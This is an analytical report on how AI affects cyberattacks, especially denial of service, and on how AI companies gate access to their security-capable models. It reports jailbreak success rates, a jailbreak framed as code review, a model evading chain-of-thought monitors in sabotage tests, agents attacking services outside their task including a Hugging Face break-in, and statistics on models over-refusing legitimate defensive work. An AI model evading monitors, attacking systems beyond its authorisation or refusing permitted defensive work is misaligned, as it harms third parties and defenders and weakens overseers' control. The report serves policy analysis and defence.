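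AI companies see little beyond the use of their own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to build attack tools. That share covers only people who used Claude and were caught. People who run a model on their own computer do not appear in any company's records. The FBI found that the copies of ARTEX under attackers' control mostly ran on inexpensive Chinese models, so most of that activity would not appear in Anthropic's or Google's account data.

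Reports rarely include failed attacks, so it is hard to tell whether an attacker was more skilled or just made more attempts. If the criminal in the AWS case tried 6,000 firewalls, the success rate was about 10%. If the criminal tried 600,000, it was about 0.1%, and the criminal succeeded mainly through persistence. The difference matters to a company deciding how to defend itself. In the simple formula for expected harm, the number of successful break-ins is roughly the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI could have raised any of the three.

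Reports of ARTEX could also increase even if attacks stayed level. Once the FBI has described a tool and published its traces, victims can recognise attacks that they would previously have filed as ordinary scanning. Estimates of how widely people use the tool are hard to compare because their methods differ, and all of them may include defenders and researchers. The FBI cited more than 1,600 copies visible on the internet in early November, ThreatRoundup reports a count of 8,427 between June and late November, and Infosecurity Magazine gives 8,105 machines running tools of this general type.

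### Faster, cheaper, or new?

Of the four claims about AI speeding up attacks, the reports best support the claim that attackers can run more attacks at once. The Claude campaign needed minutes of human attention for hours of work, and the AWS attacker worked in dozens of countries with little skill and few or no colleagues. Some of that scale comes from ordinary automation, which has scanned the internet for weak passwords for decades. Agents seem to also automate the work after the first login, when a fixed script is much less useful because each victim's network is different.

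The evidence that individual attacks are faster is weaker. The FBI reported privileged access in less than three hours, but only for some intrusions, probably the fastest, and it gave no comparable time for attackers without AI. Speed would still matter a lot to defenders. If they had a 10% chance per hour of noticing and removing an intruder, as in the earlier Zero Energy example, a three-hour attack would go undisturbed about 73% of the time (0.9³).

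None of the reports identifies someone who became an attacker because of AI. AWS's case shows that a person of low-to-medium ability can get further with AI than their skill would suggest, but this person was already willing to attack companies and could run standard hacking tools. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. That is a claim about what the tool makes possible, and the government breaches, at least, look more like the work of professionals.

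The reports contain hardly any new methods of attack. The best-documented exception to the general pattern of attacks on old weaknesses is the zero-day that Google reported, but it is a new flaw of a familiar kind, and there is no sign that it was used successfully against anyone. Malicious software that queries a language model while it runs is a better candidate for a new method. Google's Android example does this. So does LameHug, which, according to ITPro, Ukrainian authorities linked to a Russian state group and which had a model write its attack commands. Such software could be harder to recognise because its commands can differ between machines. Defenders also have a new way to stop it, because it loses the abilities that depend on the model if the provider cuts off access, unless the attackers supply their own model.

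## Denial of service: what the evidence shows

Researchers have measured AI's effect on denial of service much less than its effect on intrusion. The cyber ranges, human trials and incident reports described so far are almost entirely about intrusion. The evidence on denial of service is mostly traffic counts from companies that sell protection against attacks, software flaws that models have found, and a benchmark that counts causing an outage as one of several ways to succeed.

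### Why few tests cover it

Agents in cyber ranges earn points for taking control of machines, so an agent would earn none for knocking a server offline and might cut off its own route to the next machine.

A disabled range also ends the test run, though operators can load a fresh copy for another. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of attack planning for cyber defence exercises, ran two AI tools three times each on a network with four compartments. Infrastructure problems stopped the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours. Such problems have many possible causes, so this is not evidence that the agents caused an outage.

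Floods are also hard to test in a range because they need real bandwidth. A range inside one large server has no internet connection to fill, and a full-size flood over real networks would harm bystanders. *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026), a report on the second half of 2025 by NETSCOUT, which sells protection against these attacks, describes infected home devices sending out more than 1 terabit per second. The traffic broke equipment inside the broadband providers' networks and affected uninvolved subscribers.

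Researchers have built testbeds to study denial-of-service attacks. On DETERLab, a shared US facility, they could connect isolated physical machines in a chosen layout and send ordinary and hostile traffic through them. Such testbeds let researchers observe how a server or a defence behaves under load, though not at the scale of a botnet with millions of devices.

Replaying recorded attacks takes fewer resources. *Holmes* (2026) replayed recorded and synthetic floods in a simulation to test an AI agent on the defending side. The agent used a small language model to examine samples of the traffic and give a verdict on each incident. A recording doesn't react to what the defender does, so this kind of test measures how well the defender diagnoses attacks and provides no evidence about an AI attacker.

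### What a language model can't supply

The size of a flood depends on how many devices send it and how much each can send:

devices needed = attack traffic ÷ traffic per device

A flood of 1 terabit per second is 1,000,000 megabits per second. If each device sends 10 megabits, the attacker needs 100,000 devices, and a language model adds none. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company that also sells protection, gives rough sizes for what different targets can withstand. At 10 megabits per device, these translate into botnets of very different sizes:

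| Attack traffic | What it can do | Devices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | Overwhelm a server or website | 10 |
| 100 gigabits per second | Take most unprotected data centres offline | 10,000 |
| 1 terabit per second | Strain even major internet infrastructure | 100,000 |

Ten megabits per second per device is a realistic figure. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated that Aisuru, the largest botnet of the time, had 1 to 4 million infected devices. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives the record attack as 31.4 terabits per second. An attack of that size using all of Aisuru's devices would require about 8 to 31 megabits per second from each.

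Some botnets now look even larger. StormWall, a DDoS protection company that works in Russia, counted 9.4 million addresses in one botnet in July 2026, compared with 3.1 million in the largest a year earlier (CNews, *Эксперты StormWall выявили ключевые тренды в области DDoS-атак в России*, 2026). At 10 megabits per second each, 9.4 million devices would produce 94 terabits per second, three times the record. Either the devices don't all attack at once, or there are fewer devices than addresses because home internet addresses change.

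Attackers can also use fewer, stronger machines. A hijacked cloud server that sends 1 gigabit per second produces as much traffic as 100 such home devices. In *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'*, Woollacott (2026) reports that very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers have made attacks more intense, even though their number may be falling.

AI could help attackers indirectly by taking over more devices, but it probably adds little because they can already build botnets without much skill. NETSCOUT found that botnets mostly spread through long-known flaws in routers and cameras, some dating from 2015 and 2017, and by guessing passwords. Many owners never fix these devices. AI could matter more if owners became better at fixing old flaws and botnet operators had to find new ones.

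Bandwidth also doesn't limit every attacker. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of the network-layer attacks (those aimed at a target's connection, not at an application) that Cloudflare (2026) blocked stayed under 1 gigabit per second, a rate that 100 devices could produce and anyone can rent. Limited bandwidth therefore protects mainly large, well-defended services, and AI would have to help with small attacks in some way other than adding bandwidth.

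### Crash flaws that models have found

The clearest evidence that AI can help is on attacks that crash a service. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network connections. The researchers told the model to look for vulnerabilities, and nobody helped it after that. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

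The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker using the OpenBSD flaw could crash the same machines repeatedly until their owners installed the fix.

This is strong evidence that the model can find crash flaws, since the flaw was real and had survived decades of expert review. It isn't evidence of an outage, because the researchers worked on isolated copies with the source code available and reported what they found. They also had a reason to make the model look impressive, since Anthropic announced it the same day, but the central claim is easy to check because a fix exists.

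Crashing software also seems to be easier for a model than taking control of it. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash from each of roughly 7,000 starting points on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took full control of ten targets, or about one for every 60 crashes. The older Claude Opus 4.6 caused well over a hundred minor crashes and never took full control. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software for sharing one machine among several customers. Carlini and colleagues judged the flaw easy to use for denial of service, but the model could not build a working exploit that did more.

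Restrictions that track only whether a model can take over machines may therefore come too late for this kind of attack. But not every one of the 595 crashes is a way to take a service down. A crash in a test becomes a denial of service only if an outsider can send the same input to a running service and the service doesn't recover by restarting.

### CVE-Bench counts outages, but not separately

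*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) includes denial of service among the outcomes it scores. It contains 40 serious flaws, all published between May and mid-June 2024, in real web applications. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, such as stealing files, changing the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. To check for an outage, the grader tries to load the site's main page.

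In 2025, agents running on GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the benchmark's flaws when they had to find them, and up to 25% when given a short description, with five attempts at each flaw. Those scores are now out of date. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested four Chinese open-weight models on a later version of the benchmark, using an agent that rewrites its own scaffold after each failure. The models solved 25% to 37.5% of the tasks without a description and 32.5% to 45% with one.

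The scores provide little evidence about denial of service, because an attack that achieves any of the benchmark's goals counts as a success. Zhu and colleagues wrote 40 sample solutions to prove that the flaws were exploitable, and seven of them work by making the service unavailable. The benchmark also leaves out flaws that only cause a crash, like the one in OpenBSD. It includes only flaws rated "critical", which means at least 9 out of 10, and a flaw whose only effect is an outage can score at most 8.6 in the rating system it uses.

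The check is also crude. It would pass both an agent that planned an outage and one that broke the site while trying to steal data. It doesn't measure how long the outage lasts, and it would probably count a very slow site as working.

### Writing tools, choosing targets and running attacks for hire

Most people who launch a flood rent a botnet or similar capacity from an attack-for-hire service, often called a "booter" or "stresser", and don't write any software themselves. According to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), these services offer free trials, subscriptions of up to about $20,000 a month and control panels with the settings already filled in.

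NETSCOUT reports that the services have begun to add AI assistants. A customer can describe the desired result in plain language, such as disrupting a site during European business hours, and the assistant chooses the method and timing. It can also suggest a different part of the target after a failed attempt. Darren Anstee, a chief technology officer at NETSCOUT, told Verdict that users no longer need to understand anything about how such an attack works.

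But users of these services didn't need to understand much before. Compared with the control panel and its ready-made settings, the assistant can't add much for beginners. It has more room to help with the next steps, choosing a weak part of the target and adjusting after a failure, because these take some skill. This part of the claim is the most worth testing.

NETSCOUT's evidence for the change is thin. The company names one attack-for-hire service with an AI assistant and one scanning tool whose makers used ChatGPT to improve code for a known flaw. It also counted 219% more mentions of malicious AI tools in underground channels and 52% more discussion of how to get around models' safeguards. Mentions include advertisements and idle talk, and neither count is specific to denial of service. The report describes what an assistant can do but gives no figure for attacks launched through one.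 Sellers in this market also exaggerate, and Help Net Security notes that nobody has independently verified their claims that they can get past particular defences.

There is even less evidence that AI improves the choice of targets and timing. NETSCOUT found that Keymous, a group that attacked 60 organisations in 2025, launched more than 30% of its attacks around 06:00 UTC, as the working day started in North Africa and the Middle East. NETSCOUT describes this timing as directed by people. Attackers could already choose a bad moment for the victim easily, so an AI that does it saves them only a little planning.

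### What the traffic records show

The companies that filter attack traffic publish the only regular large-scale counts. Cloudflare's figures for 2026 show small and very large attacks moving in different directions. The numbers come from its own reports, The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026):

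| Quarter | Network-layer attacks | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | – | 219 |
| January–March 2026 | 10.0 million | 130 |
| April–June 2026 | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July–September 2026 | 18.2 million | 251 |

The July–September total was 208% higher than a year earlier. Only about one attack in 72,500 exceeded 1 terabit per second, so headlines about record attacks describe very few of the attacks in the total.

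NETSCOUT's counts grew much more slowly. It recorded 8,088,463 attacks in the second half of 2025, a number it called relatively stable, and attacks peaked at about 30 terabits per second. *Attacks on Demand* (NETSCOUT, 2026) reports more than 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. Attacks above 1 terabit per second or 1 billion packets per second rose by 1,286%.

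Akamai, another company that sells protection, reports in *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026) that attacks on applications grew by 104% between 2023 and 2025, and by 61% in 2025 alone. Knowledge of the target matters more in these attacks than in network-layer attacks, which fell slightly in number but became larger.

The totals differ so much partly because each company sees mostly its own customers' traffic. The companies may also count attacks differently. Attackers sometimes spread a flood across a thousand addresses in the same network so that no single address looks suspicious, and a company could record this as one attack or as a thousand.

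None of these counts measures lost service. Cloudflare counts attacks it blocked. NETSCOUT found that internet providers took action against about 23% of the attacks it observed in early 2026, but some of the other targets had their own protection, and some attacks were probably too weak to matter. The internet's root servers, which direct computers to the right part of the address system, suffered at least 38 significant attacks in 2025 and stayed available throughout.

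### Is AI behind the growth?

The evidence suggests that botnets drive very large attacks. Help Net Security reports that much of the growth NETSCOUT saw came from operators linked to Aisuru, Kimwolf, Jackskid and their successors. In Cloudflare's data, the number of attacks above 1 terabit per second then fell by 69% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while AI models became much better at hacking. If AI were the main cause of these attacks, their number should not have fallen so sharply.

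Cloudflare says the fall may be linked to police action against four large botnets. This explanation also has a weakness, because The Hacker News dates the action to March, before the surge of April to June. Successor botnets could have caused the surge and then lost devices or customers, but the counts don't show this.

AI could have more effect on small attacks than on large ones. Cloudflare attributes the rise in short, low-volume attacks to DDoS-for-hire services, which is where an AI assistant would help. But the traffic looks the same whether a customer used an assistant or clicked a button. Neither of Cloudflare's 2026 reports attributes the growth to AI.

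Akamai attributes much of the growth in application attacks to their being easier to launch from botnets, "especially with the help of AI technology", but it presents no data that isolate AI's share. In the same report, it says many of these attacks come from cheap, basic bots that send requests without first studying the target, which is the step a capable model would add. Application attacks did not grow everywhere. Cloudflare blocked 14.4 trillion hostile web requests in the third quarter of 2026, slightly below the average of 14.8 trillion for the two quarters before, but StormWall counted 3.5 times as many application attacks in Russia as a year earlier.

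The strongest claims come from NETSCOUT. In a promotional summary of its report, it calls AI-enhanced attacks "an operational reality" and warns that organisations that put off modernising their defences face greater risk (NETSCOUT, 2026). A NETSCOUT engineer quoted in ITWeb's *AI superpowers DDOS attacks* credited AI with record-breaking attacks, but his example was the Aisuru botnet, whose size is enough to explain its records. Six months later, in the published summary and key findings of its next report, NETSCOUT didn't mention AI and attributed the growth in attacks to DDoS-for-hire services and home devices.

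All these companies profit from fear of attacks, so they have a reason to publish large totals, and a new kind of threat is an especially good reason for customers to buy a new product. NETSCOUT's account of AI assistants could still be true, but because of this financial interest, a claim about AI needs more support than a rising total, which botnets and cheap rentals can explain without AI.

### Outages that nobody intended

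An intruder can knock a service offline by accident. Scanning, guessing passwords and testing exploits all put load on a server, and a failed exploit can crash the program it targets. Such accidents happened before AI agents existed. NETSCOUT reports that botnets have unintentionally strained mobile networks with the traffic they generate while spreading to new devices.

Agents could make such accidents more common because they work quickly and in large numbers. For example, 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident, would send a site 6,000 requests per second if each sent five. That traffic would hardly affect a large platform but could overload a small company's server.

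Direct evidence is limited to a few cases. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target. In the experiments on simulated networks, AI defenders caused outages themselves by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. The NCSC reported in its November notice that some automated attacks had made services unavailable, which could have been the result of either a deliberate attack or an intrusion attempt that overloaded a server.

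Whether the attacker intended an outage matters a lot for measurement, even if it hardly matters to the victim while the service is down, because an attempt to steal data that ends in an outage may appear in the statistics as denial of service, as a technical fault, or not at all.

### What a good measurement would record

A useful test would start with ordinary users. A program can send normal requests to the service throughout the test and record how many get an answer in time:

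service lost = 1 − (share answered in time during the attack ÷ share answered in time before it)

If the service normally answers 99% of test requests and answers 9.9% during an attack, it has lost 90% of its service. The test should also record how long the loss lasts and how long the service takes to recover, since one server may restart in ten seconds while another needs an engineer.

Researchers also need to measure the resources the attacker used. An attack that takes a site down with 50 megabits per second uses 1/2,000 of the traffic of one that takes 100 gigabits per second. AI would probably help by reducing the traffic an attack needs. To test this on an isolated testbed, researchers could give two groups the same capacity and control panel, and give only one group an AI model. If the group without AI kept the service down for an average of 5 minutes per hour and the group with AI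 for 15, the uplift would be 10 minutes per hour. Because both groups would have the same capacity, botnet size could not explain the difference.

Tests should run with automatic defences switched on. In Cloudflare's data for the third quarter, 96% of network-layer attacks ended within ten minutes, so a test that relies on a person to respond would leave out most of what protects real services.

Existing cyber ranges could collect some of this with little extra work. The attack-and-defence games in CAIBench already check every service each minute. A range could do the same during an intrusion test, record any outage, restore the machine from a copy and let the agent continue. Evaluators would also need to record whether the agent meant to cause the outage, which they can often judge from its logs.

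The best unused source of evidence on real attacks may be the attack-for-hire services. The police operation that Cloudflare describes took down 53 internet domains and targeted more than 75,000 users. If investigators obtain the order records of a service that offers an AI assistant, they could see how many customers used the assistant, whether those customers were new, and whether their attacks kept targets offline longer than attacks launched from the ordinary control panel.

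## Company rules on who may use these abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models that can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software. Each company limits what ordinary customers can do with them and loosens the limits for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, an arrangement known as vetted access. In April 2026, OpenAI began to focus less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

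### How OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ties the abilities of a model to the protections it needs. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has treated some models as "High" since February 2026. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
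- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when it has only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. Although it had not finished testing, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Acting before the danger was confirmed was sensible, because a false alarm would delay work by some weeks, while missing a dangerous ability could put it in criminals' hands.

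On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, citing automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. The benchmarks probably mattered less, because tests such as ExploitBench start from a known flaw, and the first condition is about unknown ones. In the expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

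This is strong evidence that Astra can attack hardened software, but it fits the definition loosely. The definition refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number, and one browser and one operating system may not be enough. OpenAI also summarised the threshold as working without a person "guiding each step", which is weaker than working without human intervention. If an expert chose the target and checked on progress, Astra could still meet the summary but perhaps not the definition.

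OpenAI did not list any cyber range among its evidence, so it had less evidence for the second condition. The best evidence for that condition came three months later, when Astra succeeded on Zero Energy with only a goal to work from.

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite the rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, with stronger safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, screens requests with automated filters, and looks for signs of misuse afterwards. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

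OpenAI tested the refusals with a set of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the filters may stop some that the model doesn't refuse, so this is not an estimate of how often misuse succeeds, but it does explain why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

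### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's vetted access programme is called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work, and its Red tier also covers authorised attacks, such as penetration tests. OpenAI currently gives each group the following access:

| Access | Who can get it | Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards | None |
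| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue reduces refusals on some less capable models, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI said in September that Blue would get Astra's advanced security abilities after a small group of testers did, and the company is still working on this.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made so little difference because it removes the filters around the model but not the model's own trained refusals. OpenAI doesn't want Blue users to get help with these requests, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how much Blue helps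 with ordinary defensive work.

An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside service first checks an organisation that applies, then OpenAI reviews whether it is suitable. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets a company control all its employees' logins in one place. Access is off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. Customers may use it only for their own internal security work and may not resell it, though OpenAI runs a separate programme for security companies that want to build the models into their services.

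In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and also rated Critical, giving it first to selected Red customers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI monitors whether the model acts outside the user's authorisation, protects against stolen credentials and still blocks some high-risk requests.

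Those measures are meant to catch misbehaviour by the model as well as by the customer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether the model will attack a tempting service outside its task. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. With instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in every test. In 10,000 runs without instructions, these rates would mean about 7 unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Cyber and about 551 by its predecessor. Even the lower rate could lead to more than seven attacks at the scale of the July test, in which OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents.

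The OpenAI rule that Daybreak users accept prohibits compromising the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of a system without authorisation. The rule does not name denial of service, but availability covers knocking a service offline.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, and a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which has safeguards lifted in some areas. The group came from Project Glasswing, whose roughly 200 members already had Mythos Preview.

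Fable 5 hands certain risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so a defender whose harmless request sets off the filter may still get an answer, though a worse one. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that these handoffs happen in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions unrelated to security, so the share among security professionals is probably much higher.

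Anthropic has since opened Mythos to more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work covered | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
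| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access must provide a professional accreditation or similar proof. A small firm without one can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has done recent client work. Organisations must also confirm that they run background checks and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

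Anthropic stores verified users' data to look for misuse, unless their organisation is exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

An independent researcher who passes an identity check can use Anthropic's Mythos with looser safeguards through Defense Access, but can't get reduced refusals on OpenAI's Astra through the ordinary application. Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits, so both companies reserve the most offensive work for organisations.

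Anthropic has the most explicit rules on denial of service. Its *Usage Policy* forbids all customers from carrying out denial-of-service attacks and from developing tools for these attacks or for managing botnets. Denial of service also stays prohibited in every verification tier. The *Usage Policy* has an exception for authorised security testing, but the list of activities prohibited in every tier has none, so it is unclear whether a verified company could use Claude to test how much traffic its own servers can handle.

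A ban of this kind is easier to enforce against flooding attacks than against attacks that crash a program. Few defenders need to build a botnet, so a request for botnet software is suspicious in itself. But a defender may need an input that crashes a program to confirm that a flaw is real, and sending the same input to another company's server is an attack. Blocking every such request would block a lot of the vulnerability research that vetted access is meant to allow.

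### Google's Fairwind programme

Google at first restricted what the tool could do more than who could use it. In July 2026, it gave governments and trusted partners access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only inside CodeMender, its agent for finding and repairing flaws. A spokesperson said in The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026) that this makes it easy to allow defensive functions and disable other cyber activity. Someone who stole access to CodeMender would get a repair tool instead of a general hacking assistant. But the tool would also be less useful to professional testers, who need to attack systems.

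In September, Google set up the Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes it as early access for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence* reports that more than 650 partners take part. Partners may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration-testing teams, and they must use protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

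By October, Google was relying more on choosing who could use its models. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that a select group in Fairwind would be the first to get a new general model, without its guardrails. Business Today reported in *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* that Google also limited initial access to its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, while it continued to evaluate safeguards.

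### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access argue that defenders outnumber attackers and that safeguards mostly get in the defenders' way. The best data on this come from Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, who studied 2,390 interactions with language models during a US student competition. The students were defending live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Models refused outright in 12.2% of the conversations:

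| Task | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Making a system more secure ("hardening") | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse if the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and explaining that the work was defensive did not remove the effect. Refusals were therefore tied much more closely to the wording of a request than to its purpose. The study appeared in March 2026, before the current models and access programmes, and students who were refused could often rephrase their requests. It is still better evidence than individual users' complaints because it also counts the requests that models accepted.

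There are many complaints, though. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a blocked question about the settings of a common programming tool. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer says Claude found a simple flaw in the engineer's own product, but safeguards then blocked the one-line fix. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need verification to patch known issues, so this was presumably a false alarm. The engineer was unwilling to hand over a passport and wait for approval to make the fix.

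Defenders with access have used it well. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, and that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Refusals can do damage in an emergency. *When guardrails go wrong*, a July 2026 opinion piece, argues that during the Hugging Face break-in, guardrails kept closed models from helping the defenders, who got help from an open model instead.

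The last argument is that attackers have other tools. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in response. The government was concerned about a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read a program's code and fix its flaws. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that more than 100 security leaders and experts signed an open letter against the order. They argued that this was ordinary secure code review, that several other models could do it, and that the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

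The strength of this argument depends on whether refused attackers get help elsewhere. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a model for help with exploits, and that 100 of them are attackers and the rest are defenders. A filter that refuses 90% of the attackers and 12% of the defenders turns away 90 attackers and 1,188 defenders, or about 13 defenders per attacker. That could easily be worthwhile if the attackers gave up, because a refusal usually just delays a defender, while an intrusion can cost a company millions. If nine in ten of the refused attackers got equally good help elsewhere, the filter would stop only nine attackers and would refuse 132 defenders for each one.

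### The case for narrow access

The counterargument is that the alternative models are less capable. Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so an attacker who has to use an older or weaker model may lose a lot of capability. The letter's claim that other models could do the same work was about one jailbreak in June, so it doesn't show that other models match the strongest ones released since.

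Supporters of narrow access point out that attackers pretend to be defenders, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did. A filter can't verify such a claim from the text of a request, which is a good reason to check identities. But a determined state could pass an identity check by registering a real company and hiring certified testers. A small penetration-testing firm would be the obvious cover, so stricter checks would hurt honest small firms most.

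Vetting users at the start doesn't prevent someone else from using their accounts later. The attacks of autumn 2026 involved both stolen login keys for AI models and illegally resold access. Thevergetoday's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026) reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model. The companies have responded with physical security keys, short-lived access keys and approved network addresses. These make stolen passwords much less useful but don't stop an employee from abusing legitimate access.

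One bad account could also do a lot of harm. GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the same testing system. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. OpenAI used the results to prepare fixes, but a thief with the same access could have kept the exploits. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users cap the number of people, but each person can run many agents.

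Supporters of wide access can answer that companies monitor vetted users and can cut them off, but this safeguard depends on the monitoring being effective. OpenAI monitors partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in sabotage tests when testers told it to. A malicious customer could give the same instruction. OpenAI thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and it also monitors what the model does, which is harder to disguise.

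There are hardly any figures on misuse by vetted users. Anthropic's count of banned accounts ends in March 2026, and its verification programme began in April, so the count doesn't measure how well the checks work. A company could test its checks by paying people to apply under false identities and reporting how many were approved. It could also publish how many approved accounts it later removed and how many honest applicants it rejected.

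Those figures would be more useful than another refusal rate, because both sides accept some form of vetting and disagree mainly about how strict it should be. Delays also matter, and Anthropic is already missing its two-week target for Red Team Access because of high demand. Some researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, but the subsidy doesn't address the wait for approval.

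Restrictions mostly delay attackers' access to the strongest models, and not for long if Peter Haigh is right that comparable models will be openly downloadable during 2027. The delay helps only if defenders find and fix flaws in their systems before then, so restrictions help much less if most defenders can't use the strongest models either.

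## Open-weight models, governments and the law

Identity checks, filters, monitoring and account bans all depend on the company running the model on its own servers, where it can refuse or record each request and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. The developer then sees none of those users' requests and has no accounts to close.

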